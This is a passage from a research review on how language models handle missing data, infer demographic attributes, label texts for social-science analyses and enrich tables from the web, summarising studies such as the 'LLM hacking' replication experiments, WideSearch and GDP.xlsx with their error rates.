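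In hospital data, missing values can be informative. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested ways of predicting bloodstream infections in patients with central lines, which are tubes into a large vein. Marking which values were missing generally worked better than the other imputation methods. Doctors monitor critically ill patients more often, so a patient with many missing values may be healthier. The advantage could disappear if a hospital changed how often it runs tests.

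Some missing values in a table aren't marked as missing. A patient's record may have no diabetes code because the patient doesn't have diabetes, or because another clinic made the diagnosis and didn't share it. In *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*, Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, not a language model, to find and restore codes that should have been recorded. It was more accurate than existing imputation methods and improved later predictions from the records.

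### Uncertainty when information is missing

Multiple imputation relies on a method's answers varying more when the method has less information. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) tested whether a language model's answers do this by asking GPT-4o mini questions about 400 paragraphs. The model answered each question ten times at each of five levels of context, from the full paragraph to none of it.

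He measured the variation in two ways. *Confidence* is the share of replies that give the most common answer. *Entropy* also reflects how the remaining replies are spread over other answers, and it is zero when all ten agree. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5% as the text disappeared, but confidence was still 52%. Entropy rose steadily as the text got shorter. Entropy is the better warning sign, though still a weak one. With half of each paragraph left, it accounted for 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, compared with 19% for confidence.

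Neither measure helps when the model is consistently wrong. Without the paragraph, it gave essentially the same wrong answer every time to 41 of the 400 questions. For example, it kept answering that "AFC" stands for Asian Football Confederation when the text about American football was removed. Repeated draws for a missing table cell could also agree on a wrong value.

GPT-4o mini is a small, older model, and this was a reading test, not a table. Newer models may behave differently.

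### Differences between groups

Kim and Lee also found that their predictions were less accurate for racial minorities than for white respondents, and less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. The differences by education and income were small. For example, when a question was missing for a whole year, the AUC was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for those who hadn't finished high school.

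In lending, such differences could add to an existing disparity in how well credit scores predict default. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) cites research showing that the scores are noisier signals of default for minority and low-income borrowers. The paper doesn't examine how a language model's imputed values affect lending decisions.

Sometimes the missing value is the group a person belongs to. A bank that wants to know whether it treats applicants of different races alike may not have recorded their race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness research, suggests that language models could infer such details.

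In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested this on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. They had three language models infer race from names, then used the results to estimate two differences between white and Black voters. They compared the models with other methods, including pyethnicity (an older neural network trained on voter files) and BIRDiE (a statistical method that starts from probabilities based on surnames and counties).

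| Source of race data | Gap in Democratic registration (points) | Gap in average age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' own reports | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.5 | 4.8 |
| pyethnicity | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Haiku, with pyethnicity for the rest | 26.7 | 4.2 |
| BIRDiE | 54.1 | 4.9 |

Every method that assigns one race to each voter greatly understates the registration gap. The same error in a bank's fairness check would make a real gap in approvals look smaller than it is. The models were given only names and the country, so they couldn't use the link between race and party. BIRDiE uses party registration when it estimates race, and it comes within about a point of the true gap. BIRDiE assumes that a voter's name is unrelated to party once race and location are known, which may not hold elsewhere.

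Haiku's six-year error in the age gap has a different cause, because 4.4 years of it came from which voters Haiku left unlabelled. Haiku labelled only about half of the voters. It was correct for 89.3% of those, the best figure of any tool, but pyethnicity was correct for 90.0% of the same voters. Haiku answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were too young on average. Using pyethnicity for the unlabelled voters almost removed the error in the age gap but made the estimate of the registration gap worse, so a repair can help one analysis and harm another that uses the same column. The models tested are fairly small and newer ones have overtaken them. A model that refuses less often would have less error from missing labels.

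An estimate for a whole group is also easier to defend than a label for one person. *STRATA* (2025) presents a race-imputation model (not a language model) for checking whether lenders treat groups equally. It rules out using the model's estimates to label a specific person's race, because they aren't accurate enough and their accuracy varies between groups.

*Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) tests a way to make the imputed values themselves less biased, using Adult, a widely used table of US incomes. The original table has a bias score of 23.91, and the table completed with an existing language-model method scored 18.56. One version of the new method lowered the score to 15.31 and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 62.6%, while another lowered accuracy to about 47%. If part of the original table's score reflects real differences in income between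 groups, a completed table with a lower score understates them. That might be acceptable for training a lending model, but it would mislead anyone measuring inequality.

Deleting incomplete rows may be the fairest of the simpler ways to handle missing data. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) compared how evenly predictive models treated different groups after each method, but did not test language models. Deletion most often gave the fairest results on average, and filling gaps with the most common value or from nearest neighbours gave the least fair. A lender could delete incomplete records from a model's training data, but it would still have to decide about a new applicant whose income is blank.

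## What happens to published findings when models do the labelling: replication experiments

Many social scientists have published the labels they gave to texts by hand. Researchers can have a language model label the same texts, repeat the analysis with the model's labels and see whether the result changes.

The largest test of this kind, from 2025, uses the term *LLM hacking* for wrong conclusions, accidental or deliberate, that come from the choice of model, prompt or settings. It covers 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, such as detecting hate speech, sorting survey respondents' written answers by issue, and deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

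### What counts as a wrong conclusion

Each hypothesis in the LLM hacking study compares two groups of texts. For example, one hypothesis is that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour manifestos. The researchers ran the same logistic regression twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's labels. Each time, they recorded the direction of the difference and whether it was *statistically significant*, meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the groups were the same.

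They treated the result from the human labels as the truth, so a model's labels could lead to four kinds of error:

- A *false positive* (Type I error) is a significant difference where the human labels show none.
- A *missed effect* (Type II error) is the absence of a significant difference where the human labels show one.
- A *wrong sign* (Type S error) is a significant difference in the opposite direction.
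- A *wrong size* (Type M error) is a significant difference in the right direction but of a different size. The study's abstract calls this an exaggerated effect, but the measure counts effects that are too small as well.

The study repeated published labelling tasks, but most of the 2,361 hypotheses it tested did not come from published research. Just under half compared groups already recorded in the data, such as male and female authors. A script generated the others by splitting the texts at random, by length, or by whether they contained a certain word. Some words were chosen because they gave the largest difference between the two groups.

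The word-based splits may also be a harder test for models than many real research questions. For example, if a model interprets tweets that mention Trump differently from other tweets, the comparison between the two groups will contain differential error.

### How often the conclusions were wrong

The table shows the results for four of the models and for labels assigned at random. The number in a Llama model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

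| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong signs | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | |

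GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of the 18 models, at about 31%. This figure is the average of two error rates, although the abstract describes it as the share of hypotheses with a wrong conclusion. Where the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels gave a false positive 26.3% of the time. Where they showed a difference, its labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time, for a total of 36.0%. A researcher's share of wrong conclusions would therefore be above 31% if most of the effects they test are real, and below 31% if most are not.

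An overall risk of 50% is a poor result under this scoring. Someone who ignored the texts and always reported "no difference" would get exactly that, because they would have no false positives but miss every real effect. The smallest Llama model did no better.

Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the estimated size of the effect was within 10% of the estimate from the human labels only 2.7% of the time.

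The risk varied so much between tasks that the average of 31% is a poor forecast for any particular project. With GPT-4o, it was 2% for detecting humour, 7% for deciding whether a news article was relevant to the research topic and 49% for judging a news article's political ideology. For some models, the risk exceeded 65% on the hardest tasks, such as rating the factuality of news sources.

The researchers also flipped human labels at random until they scored only as well as a model's, to test whether the model's errors were more harmful than random ones. On several tasks, some models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the randomly flipped labels did, which suggests that those models' errors were related to the groups being compared.

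### How much depends on the yardstick

One changed label can move a result across a significance threshold and change the conclusion. Suppose an expert reads 500 loan files from each of two branches and finds false statements in 50 files at one branch and 70 at the other. A logistic regression gives a *p-value* of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not significant. If a model's labels match the expert's on 999 of the 1,000 files, and the one mismatch is an extra file flagged at the second branch, the p-value falls to 0.043. This would count as a false positive in the LLM hacking study.

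The researchers tested whether the estimates from human labels and from a model's labels differed by more than chance would explain. They did in 58–66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion, depending on the model, which the researchers take as evidence that most of the errors are substantive. But in the remaining cases, roughly 34–42%, the two estimates were too close to tell apart statistically. Even when the conclusions matched, the estimates differed by more than chance would explain in 21–28% of cases.

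The overall risk also can't realistically be reduced to zero. Conclusions based on 1,000 human labels and no model differed from those based on the full set of human labels about 20% of the time, because the sample was smaller.

Human labellers also make mistakes. The researchers removed the texts on which labellers disagreed, then treated the remaining labels as correct. Removing difficult texts makes the models' job easier, which would make the risk look too low. Any remaining human mistakes count against the models, which would make it look too high. For more than a third of the tasks, each text has only one human label, so disagreement can't be measured.

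The human results are also estimates from a limited number of texts, so the researchers ran a further check that replaced the yes-or-no verdict from the human labels with a probability that each effect exists. The overall risk changed little on average, but the mix of errors shifted. GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose by almost 12 percentage points, and its rates of missed effects and wrong signs fell. The overall figure of about 31% is therefore more robust than the split between types of error.

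### What predicts a wrong conclusion

The researchers then ran a regression on 1.4 million results to see which features were associated with wrong conclusions. Whether the human labels showed a significant difference accounted for 56.6% of the explained variance, and conclusions were more often wrong when they did show one. The labelling task accounted for 20.8%, the distance from the significance threshold for 10.2%, and the model's labelling performance for only 7.7%.

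These are shares of the variation that the regression explained, which was 15.4% of the total. Labelling performance therefore accounts for about 1% of all the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. The regression is of little help in deciding which results to distrust, especially since its best predictor requires the human labels the analyst is trying to do without.

Closeness to the threshold is more useful, because an analyst can see the p-value that the model's labels produce. Errors were most common when this p-value was near 0.05. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the risk of a false positive was close to 70%. Errors were less common when the p-value from the model's labels was far from the threshold, but a considerable share of those results were still wrong.

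High labelling performance gave only limited protection. The study measured performance by *weighted F1*, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On one task, which used 489 essays written by children, some models scored 0.93 and still had an overall risk of 50%. One likely reason is the small number of essays. If about 7% of the labels are wrong, about 34 essays are mislabelled, which can easily change a comparison between two groups if the category is rare.

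Prompt wording made a large difference to labelling performance. The best and worst prompts for the same model and task were more than 10 percentage points apart on average. Prompt design accounts for only about 0.1% of the explained variance in this regression, but the regression holds performance constant, so it attributes the effect of any improvement in the labels to performance, even if a better prompt produced it. The researchers also measured only two features of the prompts, whether they included examples and whether they were detailed or brief. The result therefore means that adding examples or detail is not a reliable fix.

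The study also reports that models were no safer on tasks where human labellers agreed. This finding is weak because the researchers had already removed most of the disagreement. Of the tasks with an agreement score, all but five showed perfect agreement.

### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

The risk described so far applies to someone who picks a reasonable model and prompt in good faith. The researchers separately asked what someone dishonest could achieve by trying many combinations and reporting only the one that gave the desired result.

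For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Almost always, at least one combination also led to the correct conclusion.

These figures measure how much freedom a researcher has and are not error rates. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations. Ninety independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 99% chance of producing at least one. The tests here are not independent, because every combination labels the same texts, but the number of attempts still explains much of the result. The abstract attributes the result to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the 94.4% also depends on having 18 models to choose from,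 some of them very weak.

A reviewer might well object to a one-billion-parameter model, so the figures for the seven best models are more informative. With these models, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and a real effect could be hidden in 68.1% of cases. A paper reporting any one of these combinations would look methodologically sound.

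Researchers could manipulate human labels as well, by rewriting the instructions or choosing labellers who share their views. But they would have to pay people to read the texts again for each attempt, whereas trying another prompt costs little and leaves no trace unless the researcher reports it. The study recommends that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the study before running it on the next eligible model to be released. Researchers cannot test prompts on a model that does not exist yet, although they could still learn something from testing its predecessor.

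### What 93 papers recommend

The same researchers reviewed published advice on labelling with language models. They searched five databases for papers published between January 2022 and early March 2025 and found 1,592. They then removed duplicates, off-topic papers and papers with fewer than three citations a year, which left 93 that either tested models on social science tasks or gave advice about using them.

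Only eight of the 93 studies advise against using language models for labelling. The rest recommend it, some with conditions, and many do not call for rigorous validation. According to the review's text, only four warn that wrong labels could lead to wrong statistical conclusions, though the review cites five. About three-quarters of the studies used only English texts, so there is even less evidence for other languages.

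The review is better evidence about advice than about practice. Its search terms included "benchmark" and "outperform", which favour papers that compare models with people, so it might have missed ordinary studies that used a model to label their data. The citation rule also tends to exclude recent papers, which have had little time to be cited. Since the search ended in March 2025, the review can't show whether the advice has changed in response to the newer work on correcting labelling errors.

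### Two published studies with eight models

Yang and Wang, whose simulated drug study showed how an accurate annotator can badly distort an estimate, also reran two published analyses. They describe their eight models as open-source and commercial, but according to their appendix, they downloaded all eight from Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models.

In the first study, published in 2021, James Kim and colleagues trialled a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 US schools. Trained raters scored the pupils' argumentative writing for claim, evidence and conclusion. The programme raised scores in social studies writing, with an effect size of 0.44.

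Yang and Wang had the eight models score the same essays using the same criteria. The estimated effect was positive and statistically significant with every model, so a researcher using any of them would have concluded that the programme worked. But the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, and all were below the original. These differences would matter to a school district comparing the programme with a cheaper one. For science writing, the estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

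Random scoring errors could explain why every estimate is too low. If the effect is measured in standard deviations, as is usual in education research, random errors make it look smaller because they increase the spread of the scores. The expected estimate is then the original effect multiplied by the correlation between the model's scores and the human ones. This gives 0.44 × 0.73 = 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B, which had the highest correlation, and 0.44 × 0.65 = 0.29 for Gemma-3-27B.

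Gemma's estimate was 0.35, the highest of the eight, while gpt-oss-120B's was lower. Random errors alone therefore don't explain the differences between models. At least some of the models probably scored pupils in the programme differently from other pupils in ways that the human raters did not. Choosing the model that agreed best with the human scores would not have given the estimate closest to the original.

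The second study gave less reassuring results. The political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal (2019) examined economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. They theorized that the network credits Russian officials with good news and blames bad news on foreign governments or world markets. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, had labelled whom the network attributed each piece of news to. Good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be attributed to Russian officials.

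Yang and Wang found the same pattern with labels from gpt-oss-20B or gpt-oss-120B. They found the opposite with labels from Gemma-3-27B or Qwen-2.5-72B, which showed the network linking officials more with bad news. A researcher who used Gemma or Qwen would have rejected the theory.

Deciding whether a news item implicitly credits someone is much harder than finding a name in it, so any two sources of labels, including the crowdworkers, disagreed on between 29% and 66% of the items. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half. The experiment shows that the finding depends on who does the labelling, but it doesn't prove that the original finding is right, because the crowdworkers may also have misread some of the news.

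Models with similar overall ability can still disagree in this way, because they may get different questions wrong. Yang and Wang compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Pairs of models that each got more than 60% right gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions.

Two reanalyses are too few to show how often published findings would change. The original finding kept its direction in one but not the other, which is consistent with the large differences between tasks in the LLM hacking study.

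### News headlines and bills in Congress

Ludwig and colleagues proved that an estimate can be wrong even when the model's errors are guaranteed to be small. They also tested the effect of model and prompt choice in finance and politics.

In the finance example, five OpenAI models labelled news headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral for the company concerned. The researchers gave each model nine prompts, including some that asked it to act as a finance expert or to think step by step. They then related the labels to the companies' share returns over the next one, five and ten days.

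For ten-day returns, the middle 90% of the estimates for a positive headline ran from −1.58 to 1.19, while the average return was 0.59. Depending on the model and prompt, a researcher could therefore report that shares did either worse or better after good news. For one-day returns, most estimates for a positive headline were below zero and most for a negative headline were above it, the reverse of what one would expect.

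Part of this spread may come from the regression, which includes the label, the model's rating of how important the news is, and a term that combines the two. The coefficient on "positive" therefore describes a positive headline with an importance rating of zero. Few headlines may have that rating, and models may use the scale differently, so the coefficient can vary even if the labels are similar. The headlines also have no human labels, so nobody can say which estimate is closest to the truth. The example shows how much the choice of model and prompt can matter, but it is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the labels.

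The example from politics was more stable. Four models labelled 10,000 bills from the US Congress by policy topic, and Ludwig and colleagues related the topics to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's ideology and whether the bill began in the Senate. In 14 of the 15 relations they report, the middle 90% of the estimates had the same sign. The exception was the relation between Democratic sponsorship and bills about government operations, where the estimates ran from −0.014 to 0.003.

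The sizes of the estimates varied more. For health bills, the coefficient on the sponsor's ideology ranged from −0.023 to −0.006, a nearly fourfold difference. Ludwig and colleagues describe the estimates as remarkably different, which is fair for size and significance but less so for direction. The models probably agreed more about bills than about headlines because a bill's official description usually makes its topic fairly clear.

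### Would newer models do better?

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. The newest in the LLM hacking study date from the first half of 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed. The study gives some reason to expect improvement, since the risk fell from about 50% for the smallest models to about 31% for the largest.

The paper expresses doubt that further scaling will solve the problem, because the gains shrank as models grew. Moving from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by about 14 points, while moving from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by only 5. But the models compared date from roughly the same period, and later models have improved in ways other than size.

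One of these ways is reasoning before answering. The LLM hacking study effectively ruled this out by limiting each reply to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The limit may be why Qwen3-32B, a newer model designed to reason, had a slightly higher risk than its predecessor of the same size, 34.6% against 31.5%. Short replies suit simple labels, but reasoning might help a model judge a news article's ideology.

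The bills provide the best evidence on somewhat newer models, because trained annotators had already labelled them by topic. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills, ran the regressions with a model's labels and measured how often the confidence intervals contained the result from the human labels, which they took as the true value. They did this for many combinations of topic, sponsor characteristic and prompt.

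| Model | Median coverage | Coverage at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.78 | 0.39 |

In the typical analysis, close to the intended 95% of intervals contained the human result with both GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. In the worst 5% of analyses, at least 36% of the intervals missed it with GPT-4o and at least 41% with GPT-5-mini. The newer models were not clearly better, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are the small versions of GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't show how the full model would have performed.

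Yang and Wang's results are similarly mixed. The two gpt-oss models reproduced the finding about Russian television, while the older Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it. In the literacy trial, though, Gemma-3-27B came closer to the original estimate than gpt-oss-120B did.

Today's best models probably make fewer labelling errors than any of these, and on easy tasks the remaining errors may be too few to matter. How far the 31% would fall is unknown, but finding out would be fairly cheap. The prompts from the LLM hacking study are public, and running GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on all 37 tasks cost about $520.

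## How reliable added attributes are: tests of enrichment from memory, documents and the web

A checker can find a labelling error by rereading the text in the row. Enrichment adds facts from outside the table, so the checker also has to know where each fact came from and whom it describes.

Suppose applicant D's employer, Castor Group, makes car parts and has 900 staff. The lender asks a language model to add each employer's industry and size. The model searches the web for the name, finds a design consultancy also called Castor Group, and writes "design services" and "12 employees" into D's row. Both facts are true of the consultancy and confirmed by its website. The loan officer's note mentions a factory, which would have ruled out the consultancy, but the prompt contained only the employer's name.

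If 60 applicants work at the plant, all 60 rows get the same two wrong values. If the plant's new owner has cut everyone's hours and some of the 60 fall behind on their loans, an analyst would conclude that people who work for tiny design firms are bad credit risks.

A wrong match is one of four ways in which an added column can fail.

| Failure | Example | What checking the cell against its source reveals |
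|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Castor Group gets the consultancy's industry and size | Nothing, unless the checker also confirms that the source is about D's employer |
| False or outdated fact | The right Castor Group gets its headcount from before the sale | The error, if the source is correct and current |
| No traceable source | The model supplies "manufacturing" from memory | Nothing, because there is no source to open |
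| Missed record | A list of employers with new owners leaves out Castor Group | Nothing, because there is no cell to check |

### Wrong entities

*Entity linking* means matching a name in a cell to the right entry in a reference database, such as Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and organisations. Typically, a search retrieves candidate entries and a language model picks one. Zhou and colleagues point out that, in similar pipelines for matching records, the model can't recover a match that the earlier filter has dropped. Likewise, if the search returns only the consultancy, even a perfect model can't link D's employer correctly.

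*Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, 2025) tests whether a model's uncertainty identifies its wrong links. Five small open models were each given 2,000 names from tables, most with at least 45 candidate matches, and ran each name ten times at a temperature of 1.0. If the answers for a name vary between runs, a person can review it.

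| Model | Right every time | Right sometimes | Wrong every time, answers vary | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableLlama | 79% | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 43% | 15% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18% | 40% | 36% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 67% | 17% | 1% |

Varying answers are a useful warning of errors. With TableLlama, a reviewer who made no mistakes could check the 18% of names whose answers varied and leave only 3% wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same reviewer would have to check 84% of the names to leave 1% wrong.

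The last column is the problem, because no uncertainty threshold will catch a link that is wrong in the same way ten times. These repeated errors made up a larger share of the failures in the two best models. TableLlama gave the same wrong link every time for about three-quarters of the names it never got right, and Gemma-2-9B did so for about half. For the other three models, the share was between 6% and 14%. Newer models surely link names more accurately, but if the pattern holds, a larger share of their remaining errors will be repeated ones. The Castor Group error could easily be of this kind, since the same consultancy will dominate the search results in every run.

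Running every name ten times is expensive, so Bono and colleagues also trained a small statistical model to predict the variation between runs from the word probabilities in a single reply. For the two best language models, it flagged poor links nearly as well as ten runs did. Like the ten runs, it can't flag errors that recur in every run, except by accident, because it is trained to predict variation and those errors have none.

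The test was easier than a lender's table in one respect, because every name had exactly one correct entry. A small firm like Ellery & Sons may have no entry anywhere, and then the right answer is to leave the cell empty.

Models that write an entity's name from memory, without a list of candidates, can also invent one. In *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models*, Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues (2025) used a model to link names in ordinary text to Wikipedia articles. It occasionally produced titles that don't exist, which they removed by checking every title against a dictionary of real ones. This check can't catch confusion between namesakes, such as "Jaguar" the car maker and "jaguar" the animal, because both are in the dictionary.

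### Tables built from the web

Several recent benchmarks test agents on building a whole table from the web, which means finding the right records and filling in every attribute. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 such tasks based on real users' queries, half in English and half in Chinese. One task is to list the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert over 15 years, a total of 533 rows. People who did a sample of 100 tasks took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted 44 web pages per table.

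The benchmark scores cells, rows and whole tables. Cell and row scores are F1 scores, which combine *precision* (the share of the agent's answers that are correct) with *recall* (the share of the expected answers that the agent returned). A row counts as correct only if every cell in it is correct, and a table only if every row is correct and none is missing or extra.

A run published by OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, shows how much cell, row and table scores can differ. The task was to list six clinics near Fresno, California, with their county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The agent found three of the six, but gave one of them the Saturday hours of another clinic in the same chain. The cell score was 62.2%, only two of the six required rows were completely right, and the table failed.

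OpenRouter's *WideSearch* leaderboard, with runs from August 2026, covers much newer models than the original paper. Jeong (2026) built a similar benchmark, *Ko-WideSearch*, of 228 tables from Korean sources and tested 20 agents on it.

| System | Source | Cells | Rows | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, several agents | Wong and colleagues | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| One person working alone | Wong and colleagues | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
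| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenRouter | 84.0% | – | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Jeong | 74.3% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jeong | 75.5% | 52.9% | 16.2% |

Progress on WideSearch has been fast. In 2025 the best system completed 5.1% of tables (Wong and colleagues' 2026 version of the paper raises this to 7%), and a year later GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21%. One person working alone completed about the same share, although the human figure is based on only 20 tables. OpenRouter's setup also limits the models, which can read search excerpts but can't open the pages. However, the questions are public, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

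A model with a better cell score doesn't always complete more tables. In OpenRouter's runs, Claude Opus 5 scored only 68.2% on cells but completed 20.2% of tables, almost as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its errors were concentrated in the tables it failed.

In Jeong's results, finding the records was easier than filling in their cells. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on identifying which records belong in the table and 74.3% on the cells in the rows it found. The names of Korean budget airlines, for example, may all be on one page while each airline's current fleet size is on another. Across three systems examined more closely, free-text cells were correct least often (49%) and dates most often (58%). Strict marking explains little of the error, since row scores rose by less than five points when a second model gave credit for different spellings and wordings of the same answer.

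Lenders would have to deal with outdated values, but neither benchmark measures how often an agent fills in, for example, a headcount that was right two years ago. Wong and colleagues chose facts that don't change over time. Jeong included changing facts but attached a date to them, and dropped columns on which independent sources disagreed. Both benchmarks also excluded tables that a model could fill from memory, so the scores don't show how reliable memory is for well-known companies.

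### Why accurate cells leave few correct rows

If each cell has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a row with ten added columns is completely right with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Four rows in ten contain at least one error. A table of 20 such rows has 200 cells, and the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 28,000. Even if 99.9% of cells were right, the chance of a table that size having no errors would be only 82%.

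Real errors are rarely independent. In a table with ten cells per row, 95% accuracy per cell can leave anywhere from 50% to 95% of rows completely correct. The figure is 95% if every error comes from a wrong match that spoils all ten cells in its row, and 50% if no row has more than one error.

Jeong's results suggest that errors cluster within rows. His hardest tables typically have five attributes to fill in per row. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's overall cell accuracy of 74.3% would mean that about 23% of those rows were entirely correct, but it scored 48.1% on them.

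Which figure matters depends on the analysis. A lender comparing arrears between industries uses one added column, so it needs to know how accurate that column is and where its errors fall. A lender using all ten columns to decide on applicant D needs the whole row to be right, or at least every cell that could change the decision.

### Facts without a source

Wong and colleagues read through their agents' work and found that when a search returned nothing useful, the agents sometimes answered from memory and made facts up. In other cases, an agent found a relevant page but misread it, or filled the cell with a fact that was true of something else. These cells look the same as those an agent copied correctly from a good source. Models can also misread documents, as happened with contract values in one of the government cases in the next section.

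Benchmark scores depend only on whether each cell matches a reference value, so an agent's correct guess scores the same as a sourced fact. Even Jeong's reference tables record only one web address each, so a reader who wants to confirm a particular cell may have to search again.

A fact can be true even if no source for it can be found. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) examines facts missing from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. Some correct facts can't be verified because they are the kind that ordinary prose leaves out and only databases tend to record. A firm's registration number might be an example. If a lender deleted every cell without a supporting passage, it would lose some true values, probably more for small firms that few people write about.

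A second language model can judge whether a passage supports a fact, but the same paper warns that such judges tend to claim support when the evidence is incomplete. It suggests combining the judge with a separately trained model that tests whether one text follows from another. For D's employer, even a strict judge could approve "12 employees", because the consultancy's website lists Castor Group as having 12 employees.

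In their survey of data preparation, Zhou and colleagues list among the field's limitations hallucinations that persist "even in advanced agents" and a mismatch between advanced methods and weak evaluation. They see retrieval from a known collection of data as a way to attribute filled-in values to a source, but its accuracy depends on what the collection contains. The web benchmarks partly address the weak evaluation, but only for facts that have one checkable answer. They leave out columns such as "main business risk" or "reputation with customers" that a lender might also ask for.

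### Missed records

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can find and assemble facts from a document the user already has, a task closely related to enrichment. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 tasks about complete workbooks or data files, on subjects such as leases, product approvals and medical form codes. An attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria the professionals set, about 11 per task. In 39 of the tasks, the answer must include every item in a set and nothing else.

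The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. These rates are low partly because an attempt had to meet every criterion to pass. With 11 independent criteria, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass only about 40% of attempts. The tasks were also designed to be hard, since each author started from work on which AI models had failed. These results therefore don't show how often models fail at ordinary spreadsheet requests.

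One task was to build a table of tenancies whose rent discount is ending or whose tenant can use a break clause to leave early. The model Muse Spark 1.3 returned six of the nine qualifying tenancies and no others, so its precision was 100% but its recall was 67%. A property manager who checked each returned row against the workbook would find that every one qualified, and could easily conclude that the table was reliable even though three tenancies were missing.

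All three missing tenancies qualified only through a break clause, and the break clauses were listed on a separate sheet where a filter hid one of the three. The table therefore left out every tenant who could leave early but had no discount ending, and a landlord who used it to forecast rent would overlook the risk of those tenants leaving. In statistical terms, these rows are not missing completely at random.

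Stronger models also miss information that exists. When asked for the codes that identify housebound patients, GPT-6 Astra returned three of the eight and no incorrect ones. On another task, it reported that a workbook didn't identify who was handling a product's certification, but the information was on another sheet. A filled-in value of "not available" can be as wrong as a false number, and it gives the reader a reason to stop looking.

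On WideSearch, too, omissions were more common than wrong additions, and Wong and colleagues found recall well below precision for the systems they tested. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system in which several agents divide up the search, narrowed the gap between the two. Its cell recall was 79.7%, compared with 70.2% for a simpler agent, while its cell precision was only slightly higher, at 83.9% compared with 82.9%.

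Source links help a checker confirm the rows that a model returned, but they can't show which rows it missed. Finding missed rows requires a separate count or list, such as the number of tenancies in the landlord's accounts, or a person who searches the workbook independently.

### Attributes guessed from names

For some added columns that describe people, the only evidence may be a name. A lender might ask a model to fill in an applicant's gender or ethnicity. Unlike a company's industry, these are usually not in a public record, so the model can only estimate what is likely for someone with that name.

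The errors are more common for some groups than for others. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, so a model that infers gender from first names using American usage would record many Italian men as women but make few mistakes about American women. The gender column could be accurate overall but useless for comparing Italian applicants with others.

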